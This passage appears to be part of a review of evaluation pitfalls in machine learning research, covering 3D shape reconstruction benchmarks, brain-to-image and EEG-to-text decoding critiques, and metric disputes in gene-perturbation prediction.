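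Other tests do have true shapes. *AssetGen* (2026) uses 101 objects chosen by technical artists, and the best of four commercial generators had an IoU of 0.53 on them. That is still in the range where IoU is a poor measure of detail.

The most demanding of these tests comes from Meta. For *SAM 3D*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2025) asked professional artists to model 1,000 objects from ordinary photographs, where other things often hid part of the object. They aligned each output with the artist's shape and sampled a million points from each surface, which avoids the sampling flaw in the 2019 F-score. Their threshold was 0.5% of the width of the volume, stricter than the 1% recommended in 2019. SAM 3D had an F-score of 0.234, and the best of six other systems had 0.163. In separate comparisons on real photographs, people preferred SAM 3D's objects by at least five to one.

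Chen and colleagues treat recognition as a legitimate way to infer shape. A viewer who recognises an object can infer what its far side probably looks like, and the artists used the same kind of knowledge, along with symmetry, to fill in what they could not see. The "true" shape is therefore partly an expert guess. A good score on this test is evidence that a system agrees with a skilled artist, which is a reasonable goal, but it does not show how much of the system's answer came from the image and how much from prior learning.

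Neither the SAM 3D paper nor *Native and Compact Structured Latents* includes a retrieval baseline in its main comparison or tests on classes held out of training. The missing baseline is odd in SAM 3D's case, because the team had a retrieval program that searched a library for the object most similar to the photograph. Annotators selecting training data could choose its result over generated shapes. Chen and colleagues call this method "nearly guaranteed not to provide an exact 3D reconstruction", but useful when every generated shape fails. The project collected more than seven million choices between pairs of candidates, and those between a retrieved shape and a generated one could be used to measure how often people preferred retrieval.

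A newer kind of test could also favour retrieval. *Cyc3D* (2026) checks whether a system is consistent by generating an object from an image, rendering that object, and generating again from the rendering. A good lookup program would pass easily, because even if it returned the wrong chair for the original photograph, it would find the same chair again when given a picture of it. *Cyc3D* also scores how well the object matches the original image, and only that score would penalise the program for choosing the wrong chair.

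## 2024–2026: images and text decoded from brain recordings

Brain recordings are weak and noisy, so a program that reconstructs what someone saw from them has to rely far more on its training than one that reconstructs a chair from a clear photograph. In 2023, researchers published realistic pictures made from brain scans. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, tested two of the methods and concluded that the programs mostly recognised the kind of scene a person was viewing, and that an image generator made up the rest. Programs that turn brain waves into sentences did even worse, scoring about as well on random noise as on real recordings.

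### From brain scan to picture

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood flow in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Decoding programs turn these measurements into a picture in two steps. First, a translator, often a linear regression, predicts a list of numbers, called features, that describe the image the person saw. Then a generator turns the features into a picture. The translator learns from scans paired with the images people were viewing. The generator has usually been trained beforehand on a huge collection of pictures.

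Takagi and Nishimoto (2023), in *High-Resolution Image Reconstruction With Latent Diffusion Models From Human Brain Activity*, used Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text. Their translator predicts two sets of features from brain activity. The first describes how the image looks and is used to produce a rough version of it. The second represents the meaning of a caption, using CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text. Stable Diffusion then reworks the rough version to fit the predicted meaning. A similar method, Brain-Diffuser, also predicts CLIP features of the image itself.

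Both methods used the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), which contains brain scans of eight people looking at photographs from MS COCO, the same collection the 2015 captioning program copied its captions from. The goal was to reconstruct new images, so the test images had to differ from those in the training set.

### The same methods on another dataset

Shirakawa and colleagues reran both methods on NSD, and the resulting pictures again captured the content of the test images. They then tried Deeprecon, a dataset designed so that its test photographs come from different categories than its training photographs. Its test set also includes artificial images, such as simple geometric shapes, which are absent from the training set. Deeprecon had no captions, so the researchers paid crowd workers to write five for each training image.

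On Deeprecon, both methods produced realistic pictures that looked much less like the originals. They turned plain geometric shapes into realistic scenes. An older method, iCNN, gave faithful results on both datasets. It predicts features from an image-recognition network and then searches for a picture with those features.

Deeprecon has only about 8,000 scans per person, compared with 30,000 in NSD, which could have hurt the newer methods' results. The smaller dataset can't be the whole explanation, since iCNN worked with the same scans, but a method that predicts more features may need more data. The comparison also relied on judging by eye the pictures from one participant in each dataset. Kei Majima and Yukiyasu Kamitani, who co-wrote the critique, had helped to develop iCNN, so they were not neutral judges of it.

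The makeup of NSD is a better explanation. Shirakawa and colleagues mapped the caption features of its images and found only about 40 clusters, most of which they could describe with one word, such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". The training and test images fell into the same clusters. Like ShapeNet's test shapes, many test images also had close matches in the training set, similar in both layout and content.

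To test the effect of this overlap, the researchers removed a whole cluster from the training set, such as all the skiing pictures, and tested the translator on images from that cluster. As a control, they trained another translator on the same number of images with no cluster removed. They counted a prediction as correct if its features were closest to the average features of the right cluster. Accuracy fell sharply for every cluster removed from training, often to 0%. The predictions tended to fall in clusters that were still in the training set, so the translator was behaving like a classifier.

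Another of their tests is harder to interpret. They compared the predicted features with those of the true test image and all 8,859 training images, and counted how often the true image was the best match. With CLIP features, it almost never was. But the test is very demanding when the training set contains hundreds of similar pictures, and a score of "nearly 0%" could still be above chance, which is about 0.01%. The more useful finding is that the scans contained more detail than the CLIP translator recovered, since iCNN's features did moderately well on the same test.

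### Output dimension collapse

Shirakawa and colleagues use the term output dimension collapse for a translator whose predictions stay within the narrow range of features it met in training. For linear regression, the reason is visible in the formula. If y₁ to y_N are the features of the training images, the prediction for any new scan is

predicted features = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

The scan determines only the weights m₁ to m_N. Whatever the person is looking at, the prediction is a mixture of training features.

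Suppose three numbers describe every image, and all the training images show either airplanes, with features (1, 0, 0), or giraffes, with features (0, 1, 0). The translator's predictions are mixtures of these, so their third number is always 0. It can never predict a tennis match, with features (0, 0, 1), even if the scan clearly shows a tennis match. Real images of giraffes differ from one another, so the restriction is less strict in practice, but predictions still stay close to the training clusters.

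The researchers then simulated brain data to test whether more varied training would help. They kept the amount of training data fixed and changed only the number of clusters. With few clusters, the translator never identified a cluster missing from its training set, but with enough of them it identified new clusters as reliably as familiar ones. A larger dataset of the same 40 kinds of picture would therefore not solve the problem.

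The number of clusters needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of features. This is encouraging because a translator that had to train on every combination of 20 features, each with two possible values, would need more than a million examples. A translator that learns each feature separately can combine them in new ways. Shirakawa and colleagues point to a 2008 decoder that was trained on 400 random patterns of 10 × 10 black or white squares. It could then reconstruct letters and crosses because it predicted the contrast at each location separately.

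The formula above assumes that every output uses the same inputs. It did not apply to that decoder, in which different outputs depended on different voxels. *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) develops this into a general remedy, in which each feature depends on only a few voxels. Its analysis suggests that this can make it possible to reconstruct new kinds of image even with small datasets.

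### Convincing pictures from shuffled scans

For the pictures in their original paper, Takagi and Nishimoto generated five images per scan and showed the one most similar to what the person had seen. Shirakawa and colleagues tested how much this selection could achieve on its own. They ran a negative control, a test without the information of interest, by shuffling the measurements among the test images separately for each voxel. Each voxel kept the same set of values, but the resulting scans no longer corresponded to any image.

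The researchers first used shuffled scans only for the features that describe an image's look, then for the caption features as well. In both cases, choosing the output closest to the original image from five still gave convincing pictures. The selection supplied the missing information because it required knowing the original image.

Output dimension collapse makes such matches more likely. If a program produced one of 40 kinds of picture at random, a single output would be the right kind 2.5% of the time, but at least one of five would be right 12% of the time. That is more than enough to fill a figure with successes. The shuffled examples show that convincing pictures can arise without any information from the brain, but not how often this happens.

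The selection affected only the displayed pictures. Takagi and Nishimoto's scores were averages over all five images, so the result with shuffled scans does not undermine them. Their follow-up, *Improving visual image reconstruction from human brain activity using latent diffusion models* (2023), appeared before the critique and used a fairer display, with three of the five images chosen at random.

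The follow-up also considered whether Stable Diffusion might have memorised some of the test images, since about 7% of them were in its training data. Without those images, accuracy on one measure stayed at 74.3%. This is good evidence against memorisation by the generator, but it does not address the similarity between NSD's own training and test images.

### Why the scores looked good

The 74.3% comes from pairwise identification, a common measure in this field. A program gets a point if its output resembles the right image more than it resembles another image from the test set, so chance is 50%. Shirakawa and colleagues calculated what a program could score if it recognised only categories. With k equally common categories, and a probability q of winning when the other image comes from a different category, its expected accuracy is

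accuracy = (1 ÷ k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1 ÷ k) × q

A program that perfectly distinguishes two categories, but nothing within them, scores 75%. With 40 categories, it scores almost 99%. A high score is therefore not evidence that a program recovered anything beyond the category. Even the category may be unnecessary. In the experiment with missing clusters, pairwise accuracy was often above chance even though the translator could not identify the right cluster.

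The generator also limits accuracy. As a kind of positive control, Shirakawa and colleagues gave each generator the true features of an image instead of features decoded from brain activity. iCNN's pictures closely resembled the originals, but those from the two newer methods had the right content and a visibly different appearance. Even a perfect translation from brain activity to features would therefore not make the newer methods' pictures faithful to the originals.

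*BrainBits* (Mayo, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study by an independent team, measured how much of the brain signal these methods use. The team compressed the roughly 14,000 voxel measurements in each scan into a much shorter list of numbers and retrained the rest of the program. With only 50 numbers, Brain-Diffuser kept 75% to 100% of its performance, depending on the measure. When the team trained the methods on random numbers instead of scans, both image methods still scored well.

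This fits the view that the generator accounts for much of the score, but a small bottleneck is weaker evidence than it seems, because 50 numbers can distinguish a vast number of images and the program learned which 50 to keep. Since noise also scored well, keeping 95% of the score does not mean keeping 95% of the useful information. The curve would be easier to interpret if it showed only the gain over noise.

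Later work has extended the criticism to imagined pictures. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research*, reanalysed a 2024 study that reported a major advance in reconstructing mental images. The 2024 study's new components gave no discernible advantage over fair baselines. Part of the problem was circularity, because the program built its pictures to match predicted CLIP features and the evaluation then compared pictures by their CLIP features. Pictures made from those predicted features alone scored about 75% on pairwise identification, but they looked quite different from the originals and scored near chance when compared pixel by pixel.

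In *Seeing Without Seeing*, Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) review the decoding of imagined pictures and accept much of the critique. They propose a measure of how much a score depends on the brain signal, based on controls such as shuffled scans, and a checklist of ten items a study should report. None of the ten studies they examined reported all ten items in a form others could check. The measure still needs testing on independent data.

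### Sentences decoded from noise

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It is cheaper and more portable than fMRI, and a program that could turn EEG recordings into text would help people who cannot speak. Several groups have reported promising scores for such programs on ZuCo, a collection of recordings from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. The programs usually feed EEG features into a language model already trained to write fluent English.

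Many of these evaluations used teacher forcing, in which the program receives the correct previous words before it predicts the next one. This is a normal way to train a language model, but in a test it reveals most of the answer. After the words "The film was directed", a language model can guess "by" without any brain data. In real use, nobody could supply the correct words, because the program is meant to find them.

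Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested one of these designs in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, using three language models, with and without teacher forcing. They also replaced the EEG features with random numbers in training, testing or both. The table gives BLEU-1 scores, which measure the share of words in the output that match the true sentence, for one of their two combinations of reading tasks.

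| Language model | Teacher forcing | EEG in training and testing | EEG in training, noise in testing | Noise in training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | No | 13.7 | 13.9 | 14.2 |
| BART | Yes | 39.3 | 39.3 | 39.7 |
| Pegasus | No | 8.5 | 8.6 | 9.1 |
| Pegasus | Yes | 38.2 | 38.3 | 39.2 |
| T5 | No | 16.6 | 15.4 | 15.5 |
| T5 | Yes | 43.5 | 43.5 | 43.6 |

Jo and colleagues report that teacher forcing raised scores at least threefold, but on the measure in the table, the increase ranges from 2.6 times for T5 to 4.5 times for Pegasus. The increase is mostly larger on measures that count longer word sequences.

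The last column shows how well a program can score by learning only what the sentences are usually like, since it has only ever received noise. This is similar to the hypothesis-only baseline in natural language inference. The column before it shows whether a program trained on EEG depends on the EEG when it writes. BART and Pegasus did not, since their scores rose slightly when they received noise instead.

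T5 may be an exception. Without teacher forcing, it scored about one point higher when tested on EEG than when tested on noise, and the same happened on the other combination of tasks. The difference may be due to chance, and it is far too small to make the output useful.

Without teacher forcing, the programs often began sentences with "He was", regardless of what the person had read. For a review of a formulaic crime drama, the program trained and tested on EEG produced a sentence about a member of the Democratic National Committee. The sentence was fluent and resembled the Wikipedia biographies in the training set, but it had nothing to do with the review.

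### A new benchmark in July 2026

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, repeated the noise test on ZuCo with eight programs and found no statistically significant difference between EEG and noise on any measure. They blame the dataset more than the programs. EEG varies a great deal from day to day, and a program would need repeated readings of the same sentence by the same person to separate the effect of the sentence from that variation. ZuCo does not include such readings.

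Zhang and colleagues therefore built a new benchmark, COFETT. Over eight days, two people read Chinese sentences and then silently recalled them. During the last four days, they repeated each sentence 16 times. The researchers' programs predict an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a sentence's meaning, instead of text. The score is the correlation between the predicted embedding and that of the true sentence. Correlations were 0.09 to 0.17 with EEG and 0.01 to 0.07 with noise. The researchers conclude that decoding text from EEG is feasible.

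For all eight programs, the noise scores reported on COFETT are identical, to the last digit, to those on ZuCo. Different sentences in different languages would be very unlikely to give identical results, so the researchers may have reused the ZuCo figures instead of running noise on COFETT. If so, the main result lacks a negative control.

In another experiment, which does not depend on those figures, the researchers replaced the repeated sentences with new ones and kept the total recording time the same. The correlations fell to between 0.02 and 0.07. This suggests that repetition helped the programs find something in the EEG that relates to the sentence, but also that they were recognising sentences from their training data. The researchers also tried larger training sets, testing the programs on the last two repetitions of each sentence. Adding training sentences that were not in the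 test gave no improvement.

The new benchmark provides some evidence that EEG contains information about which familiar sentence a person is recalling. It does not show that a program can decode a new sentence, which was the original goal. When the programs had to produce text, their BLEU-1 scores were only about 0.2 points above the scores reported for noise.

### How much a convincing output proves

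In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) use the odds formula for benchmark scores to explain why convincing outputs can prove so little. The formula's multiplier, the likelihood ratio, is here the probability of a convincing output if the program achieved its target, divided by the probability of one if it did not.

An image reconstruction succeeds if the picture's details come from the brain activity, not from the generator's defaults or from the category alone. A good generator makes realistic pictures whatever its input. Suppose 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones look realistic. Genuine reconstructions are then only 1.06 times as likely to look realistic (0.95 ÷ 0.90), so realism is almost worthless as evidence that a reconstruction is genuine. A stricter test is whether the reconstruction identifies the right image among 100 candidates. A genuine one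 might succeed 90% of the time and a spurious one 1% of the time, which makes success 90 times as likely for the genuine one. These numbers are illustrative.

Their main example shows the effect of repeated tries. A genuine result looks convincing with probability 0.9, which is the power of the test. When the target is absent, the generator effectively chooses among 50 kinds of output, one of which looks right, so it produces a convincing output 2% of the time. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.02 = 45. If researchers make m independent tries and report the best, the probability of at least one convincing output without the target is

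1 − (1 − 0.02)^m

| Tries | Convincing output without the target | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45 |
| 5 | 10% | 9.4 |
| 20 | 33% | 2.7 |
| 100 | 87% | 1.04 |

Suppose the program had a 10% chance of being genuine before the test. A convincing output raises that to 83% if it came from a single try, but only to 23% if it was the best of 20.

An audience may be far more impressed than either figure justifies. If people imagine that the program could have produced any of a million pictures, the chance of a lucky match seems to be one in a million, and the ratio seems to be 900,000. Kamitani and Shirakawa define phantom evidence as the gap, on a logarithmic scale, between the evidence people think they have and the evidence they actually have. Higher resolution widens this gap because it increases the number of pictures people imagine were possible without adding any information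 from the brain.

Leakage, in which information about the right answers gets into the analysis, has a similar effect. If 10% of analyses leak, and a leaked analysis looks convincing half the time without the target, the rate of convincing results without the target rises for a single try from 2% to 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%. The ratio falls from 45 to about 13.

A gallery of successes is also weaker evidence than its size suggests, because pictures from the same program share the same faults. If each pair of n results has a correlation of ρ, the results count as about n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 pictures count as about nine independent ones.

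Kamitani and Shirakawa advise measuring the denominator of the ratio with a negative control that goes through the entire procedure, including any selection. In the main example, running shuffled data once would give a rate of 2%. If the real results were the best of 20 tries, the correct rate would be 33%, which researchers would find only by also choosing the best of 20 shuffled runs. The 2024 shuffled-scan test did this by keeping the best-of-five selection.

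### Assumptions and limits

The calculation assumes that the tries are independent. Five pictures from the same scan usually resemble one another, so they may count as only two or three tries. Researchers also rarely know how many analyses they could have run. Kamitani and Shirakawa therefore treat any count as a minimum and ask researchers to record the analyses they did run.

The example also keeps the power at 0.9 however many tries there are, although a program that really works would benefit from repeated tries too. If the power rose to 1, the ratio after 20 tries would be 3.0 instead of 2.7, a small difference. The effect is larger when power is low. A harder test reduces false successes but can also make genuine ones rarer, so it improves the evidence only if it raises the ratio.

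A good negative control can be difficult to build because random numbers differ from EEG in many ways besides lacking information about the sentence. A program might score higher on EEG than on random numbers because the recordings contain cues about the reader or the day. Shuffling which recording goes with which sentence keeps the recordings realistic, and shuffling only within one person's session would also preserve those cues.

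Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge that the mathematics is not new and that their main real example comes from their own research. They also address the objection that careful researchers already measure chance by shuffling their data. They answer that such tests often leave out the selection or share the leakage of the main analysis, and so underestimate how often a spurious result looks convincing.

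The ratio also depends on which claim is being tested. If someone looks at a picture of a giraffe and the program produces a picture of a different giraffe, that is poor evidence that the program recovered the image. It may still be strong evidence that the scan reveals the kind of animal, if shuffled scans rarely produce giraffes.

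## 2019–2026: gene-perturbation prediction and other scientific tasks

Simple methods have matched or beaten neural networks at recommending films or products and at forecasting quantities such as electricity use. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, cite a 2019 study that reproduced seven neural recommenders, six of which often lost to simpler methods. They also cite a 2022 study in which one-layer linear models beat Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, on nine forecasting datasets. A larger study in 2021 supported the recommender result, with simple methods beating 11 of 12 reproducible neural recommenders. In forecasting, however, by 2023 PatchTST, a Transformer that reads a series in short segments, had lower errors than the linear models on most of the same datasets.

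A similar dispute began in biology over networks that predict how a cell responds when a gene is made more or less active. The two sides disagree about the metrics as well as the networks.

### Predicting the effect of changing a gene

A gene's expression is its level of activity, which researchers measure by counting the RNA molecules copied from it. In a perturbation experiment, they use the gene-editing technology CRISPR to raise or lower the activity of a chosen gene, then measure the expression of thousands of genes in individual cells. Control cells receive a CRISPR guide that has no target. Researchers then average each gene's expression over all the cells with the same perturbation, and these averages form an expression profile.

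Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which can form about 200 million pairs, far too many to test in a laboratory. A program that predicted the results of these experiments could help researchers choose which ones to run. Several groups have trained large networks, called foundation models, on the expression profiles of millions of cells. The groups hoped the networks would learn how genes affect one another and, after further training on a few experiments, could predict the results of new perturbations.

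### Seven networks and four simple rules

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two other networks (GEARS and CPA). The first task was to predict the effect of changing two genes at once. The data, collected by other researchers, covered 100 single genes and 124 pairs that had been made more active in K562 cells, a leukaemia cell line. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues trained the networks on all the single perturbations and 62 of the pairs, tested them on the other 62 pairs, and repeated this with five random splits.

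They compared the networks with two rules that use no data on pairs. If y₀ is the control profile, and y_A and y_B are the profiles after changing gene A or gene B alone, the predictions for changing both are

no change: ŷ = y₀

additive: ŷ = y_A + y_B − y₀

The additive rule starts from the control profile and adds the two separate changes. The values are logarithms, so adding the changes multiplies their effects. If A doubles a gene's expression and B triples it, the rule predicts six times the control expression. The table applies both rules to three genes with invented values.

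| Measured gene | Control (no change) | A alone | B alone | Additive prediction | True value for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The study mainly measures error as the square root of the summed squared differences between prediction and truth. In this example, the error is √(0.1² + 0² + 1.0²) = 1.00 for the additive rule and √(1.4² + 0.5² + 1.0²) = 1.79 for the no-change rule. Almost all of the additive rule's error comes from gene 3, where A and B together have no more effect than either has alone.

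All seven networks had substantially larger errors than the additive rule on the real data, measured over the 1,000 most highly expressed genes. The overall result was the same when the researchers measured correlation instead of error, or used only the genes that had changed most.

The additive rule cannot predict cases like gene 3, which biologists call genetic interactions. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 of them among 124,000 combinations of a perturbed gene pair and a measured gene. They counted a network as predicting an interaction when its prediction differed enough from the additive rule's. No network found interactions better than the no-change rule did. The no-change rule differs most from the additive rule where the single effects are strong. It can therefore find some interactions, because in many of them strong effects combine to less than their sum. The networks also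 mostly predicted interactions of this kind. They rarely predicted that two changes would reinforce each other, and were seldom right when they did.

The second task was to predict the effect of changing a single gene that was absent from the perturbations used in training. One baseline was the mean b of all the training profiles, which gives the same prediction for every gene. The other was a linear model:

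mean: ŷ = b

linear: ŷ = G W p + b

G holds ten numbers for each measured gene, computed so that genes with similar responses in the training data have similar numbers. The list p contains the ten numbers for the gene being changed, and W is a 10 × 10 table of weights fitted to the training data. The model therefore predicts that changing similar genes has similar effects.

None of the networks tested on this task consistently beat either the mean or the linear model across three datasets. A linear model that used gene descriptions learned by scGPT or scFoundation beat the mean, but did not consistently beat the linear model that used only the training data. The most accurate method was a linear model that took its description of each perturbation from experiments on another cell line. This gave it an advantage, because those experiments had measured the effects of the same perturbations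 it was tested on. The result suggests that data from perturbation experiments are more useful for this task than data from millions of unperturbed cells.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues took some care to test the networks fairly. They asked the networks' developers to check the study's code, and kept their own original version of CPA because the developers' correction made it perform worse. They also found weak baselines in earlier work, such as the linear model in scGPT's original evaluation, which apparently predicted no change for every new gene. Their study used only four datasets, all from cell lines, and limited additional training to three days per network. A few months earlier, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) had reached a similar result with a different baseline in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*.

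### The case against the metrics

In *Diversity by Design*, Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual metrics are too insensitive to distinguish the networks from the baselines, because most perturbations change only a small share of genes. Ordinary mean squared error weights every gene equally, so small errors on thousands of unaffected genes can outweigh errors on the few affected ones.

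Suppose a perturbation changes 10 of 1,000 genes by 2 units each. A program that predicts no change has a mean squared error of 10 × 2² ÷ 1,000 = 0.040. Another program predicts those 10 genes exactly but is off by 0.25 on each of the other 990, so its error is 990 × 0.25² ÷ 1,000 = 0.062. The first program has the lower error, although only the second correctly predicts how the affected genes change.

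Mejia and colleagues therefore weight the genes:

weighted error = w₁(ŷ₁ − y₁)² + … + w_n(ŷ_n − y_n)²

They set the weights by comparing cells that received the perturbation with all other perturbed cells. Genes that differ more clearly between the two groups get larger weights, and the weights add up to 1. If the 10 affected genes share all the weight equally, the first program's error is 4 and the second's is 0.

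The choice of metric also affects what networks learn. A network trained to minimise ordinary error can do well by predicting nearly the same average profile for every perturbation, a fault called mode collapse. When Mejia and colleagues retrained GEARS to minimise the weighted error, its predictions improved and varied more. *Needles in the Haystack*, a 2026 conference paper that makes the same argument, reports gains for several types of network on independent metrics, which are much stronger evidence than gains on the metric used for training.

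In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller and colleagues (2025) tested whether each of 13 metrics could distinguish a good prediction from a useless one on 14 datasets. The useless predictions were negative controls, such as the mean profile. For good predictions, they needed a positive control, a prediction known to contain the right information.

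The obvious choice is a repeat of the experiment. Mejia and colleagues had approximated one with a technical duplicate, which uses a random half of the cells that received a perturbation to predict the other half. The duplicate contains real information about the perturbation but also random noise, and with few cells the noise can make it score worse than the mean. Miller and colleagues introduced an interpolated duplicate, a prediction between the technical duplicate and an average response.

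Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiModBench*, give a formula that shows why such a blend helps. Let a be the share of the duplicate in the blend, S the squared size of the effect specific to the perturbation, V the noise in the duplicate, and V′ the noise in the measurements it has to predict. The expected squared error is

(1 − a)² S + a² V + V′

Suppose S is 1 and both noise terms are 3. The average response (a = 0) has an error of 4, and the raw duplicate (a = 1) has an error of 6. The duplicate still improves the prediction when blended with the average. Giving it a weight of a quarter (a = 0.25) produces the lowest possible error, 3.75.

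The dynamic range fraction measures how well a metric separates the negative and positive controls. For an error whose best value is 0, a simple measure of this kind is

(error of negative control − error of positive control) ÷ error of negative control

In the example, the fraction is (4 − 3.75) ÷ 4, or about 6%. A network as good as the positive control would improve on the average by only 6%, so a tie between a network and the average is weak evidence about the network's quality. If the specific effect were stronger, with S equal to 9, the error would be 5.25 for the best blend and 12 for the average, and the fraction would be 56%. Giving more weight to the affected genes also raises the fraction, because it makes the specific effect a larger part of the score.

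Miller and colleagues found that ordinary squared error and the usual correlation often did not separate the controls well, while weighted metrics and rank-based metrics did so consistently. On these metrics, deep networks beat the mean, no-change and linear baselines, and in some cases even the additive rule.

This is a strong objection. If a metric can barely distinguish a repeat of the experiment from an average, failing to beat the average on it isn't evidence that a network learned nothing. The study came from a biotechnology company that promotes such networks for finding drug targets (Drug Discovery News, *Shift Bioscience demonstrates improved metric calibration enhances virtual cell model performance*, 2025), so the researchers have an interest in the outcome, but anyone can check the controls on public data.

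The objection does not fully explain the 2025 result on pairs of genes, because Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues got the same overall result when they scored only the genes that changed most. Weighting can also hide falsely predicted changes. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) point out in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions* that metrics restricted to the most affected genes leave out all the genes that should not change. In the example with 1,000 genes, a program could predict a large false change in all 990 unaffected genes and still have a weighted error of 0. With Mejia and colleagues' actual weights, false changes count a little, but much less than missed ones.

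### Changes that all perturbations share

The usual correlation has another weakness. It compares predicted and true changes from the control profile:

correlation score = cor(ŷ − y₀, y − y₀)

Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, show that this score can be high because perturbed cells differ from control cells in much the same way whichever gene was changed. They call this systematic variation. It can arise because the genes chosen for an experiment have related functions, or because many perturbations put cells under stress. In one dataset, 46% of perturbed cells were in the resting and growth phase before DNA copying, compared with 25% of control cells. The researchers think many of the perturbations damaged chromosomes and the cells stopped dividing in response.

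Suppose perturbations change four genes by (4, 4, 0, 0) on average, and one perturbation changes them by (4, 4, 1, −1). A program that always predicts the average has a correlation of 0.94 with the true changes for this perturbation, although it misses how this perturbation differs from the average. If the changes are measured from the average perturbed profile instead, the true changes are (0, 0, 1, −1) and the program predicts (0, 0, 0, 0), so it gets no credit.

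To measure systematic variation, Viñas Torné and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the change caused by each perturbation and the average change, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. The similarity averaged 0.76 in one widely used dataset, 0.50 in the data on pairs and 0.41 over all ten datasets. Networks scored higher on datasets with more systematic variation, with correlations across the datasets of 0.95 for GEARS and 0.91 for scGPT.

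With control cells as the reference, the mean baseline beat GEARS, scGPT and CPA on new single-gene perturbations in all ten datasets. With the average perturbed profile as the reference, every method scored low and scGPT was marginally ahead. Another test measured how often a prediction was closer to the true profile for its own perturbation than to the profiles for others. The networks barely beat the mean baseline, though scGPT did better for some groups of related genes, such as those involved in making proteins. scGPT could also partly predict which perturbations would make chromosomes unstable, ranking a perturbation that does above one that does not about 73% of the time.

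*Systema* supports Miller and colleagues' claim that a common metric favours the mean baseline, but its results are much less favourable to the networks. The two studies also disagree about squared error, though both can be right because they consider different problems. Viñas Torné and colleagues suggest squared error may be more reliable than correlation because it does not depend on control cells, while Miller and colleagues found it poorly calibrated because unaffected genes dominate it.

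### Comparisons in 2026

Later studies confirmed that the choice of metric can decide the result. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 metrics. For whole expression profiles, correlations were above 0.95 on most datasets, and weak perturbations seemed easiest to predict because the cells stayed close to the controls. For changes in expression alone, strong perturbations were easier. A deep network called PerturbNet was best at finding which genes had changed, both for new single genes and for pairs, which independently supports the claim that some deep networks do better on suitable metrics. No method consistently predicted responses in new types of cell.

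*The Delta Gap* (Gao, 2026) shows how much the correlations for predicted profiles and predicted changes can differ. On 509 new perturbations, GEARS's predicted profiles had a correlation of 0.977 with the true profiles, but its predicted changes had a correlation of only 0.076 with the true changes. The table compares methods on changes alone.

| Method | Correlation with the true change |
|---|---|
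| GEARS | 0.076 |
| GEARS retrained to predict changes | 0.179 |
| True changes from the training perturbations that GEARS treats as most similar | 0.211 |
| Average training change | 0.267 |
| True changes from the training perturbations that really are most similar | 0.592 |

The last row is a version of the oracle nearest neighbour from 3D reconstruction, since it needs the right answer to choose the neighbours. It shows that the training data contain useful matches for many new perturbations, but that GEARS is poor at finding them. The average would score much lower if the changes were measured relative to other perturbed cells, so its lead over GEARS is partly due to systematic variation. Gao also found that the scores depend heavily on how the change is defined.

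Huang and colleagues subtract the mean baseline's score from each method's score on the same test perturbation. Their main metric is the share of the 100 most strongly affected genes for which a method correctly predicts an increase or decrease. On one cell line, kernel ridge regression, a fairly simple statistical method, beat the mean by 2.3 percentage points (95% interval 1.5 to 3.2), or about two more genes out of 100. It only matched the mean on a second dataset, and the result on a third was inconclusive. Predicting the specific effect of a new perturbation therefore seems possible, but the gain was small and did not require a deep network.

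They also shuffled the predicted values among the genes to see which metrics' scores would change. The scores stayed exactly the same on two metrics that compare only the overall distribution of values, so a program could do well on them while attributing every change to the wrong gene.

*A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) reports an error in how some evaluations decide which genes a network predicts will change. Many networks predict one profile per perturbation, whereas the real data contain many cells. Evaluation software often copies the predicted profile once for each cell and runs a Mann-Whitney test as if the copies were separate measurements.

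Suppose the predicted value for a gene is higher than the values in 60 of 100 control cells. As a single measurement, this is not significant (p ≈ 0.73). If the software makes 100 copies of the value, the test statistic becomes 7.62 times as large and the p-value falls to about 0.009, although the copies add no information. In the researchers' experiments, the test classed 67.1% of 620.9 million perturbation-gene pairs as significant changes. Rankings by precision, one metric that relies on these tests, depended on how many genes the researchers scored. The method that was best on the top 50 genes lost its lead in 86.7% of comparisons at the largest number of genes.

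When Panagopoulos and colleagues limited the effect of this error, the best of eight methods was a random forest, which combines many simple decision trees. It used a public database of gene functions and beat both the linear model and the deep networks. However, the researchers ran every method on its default settings and did not test PerturbNet or scGPT.

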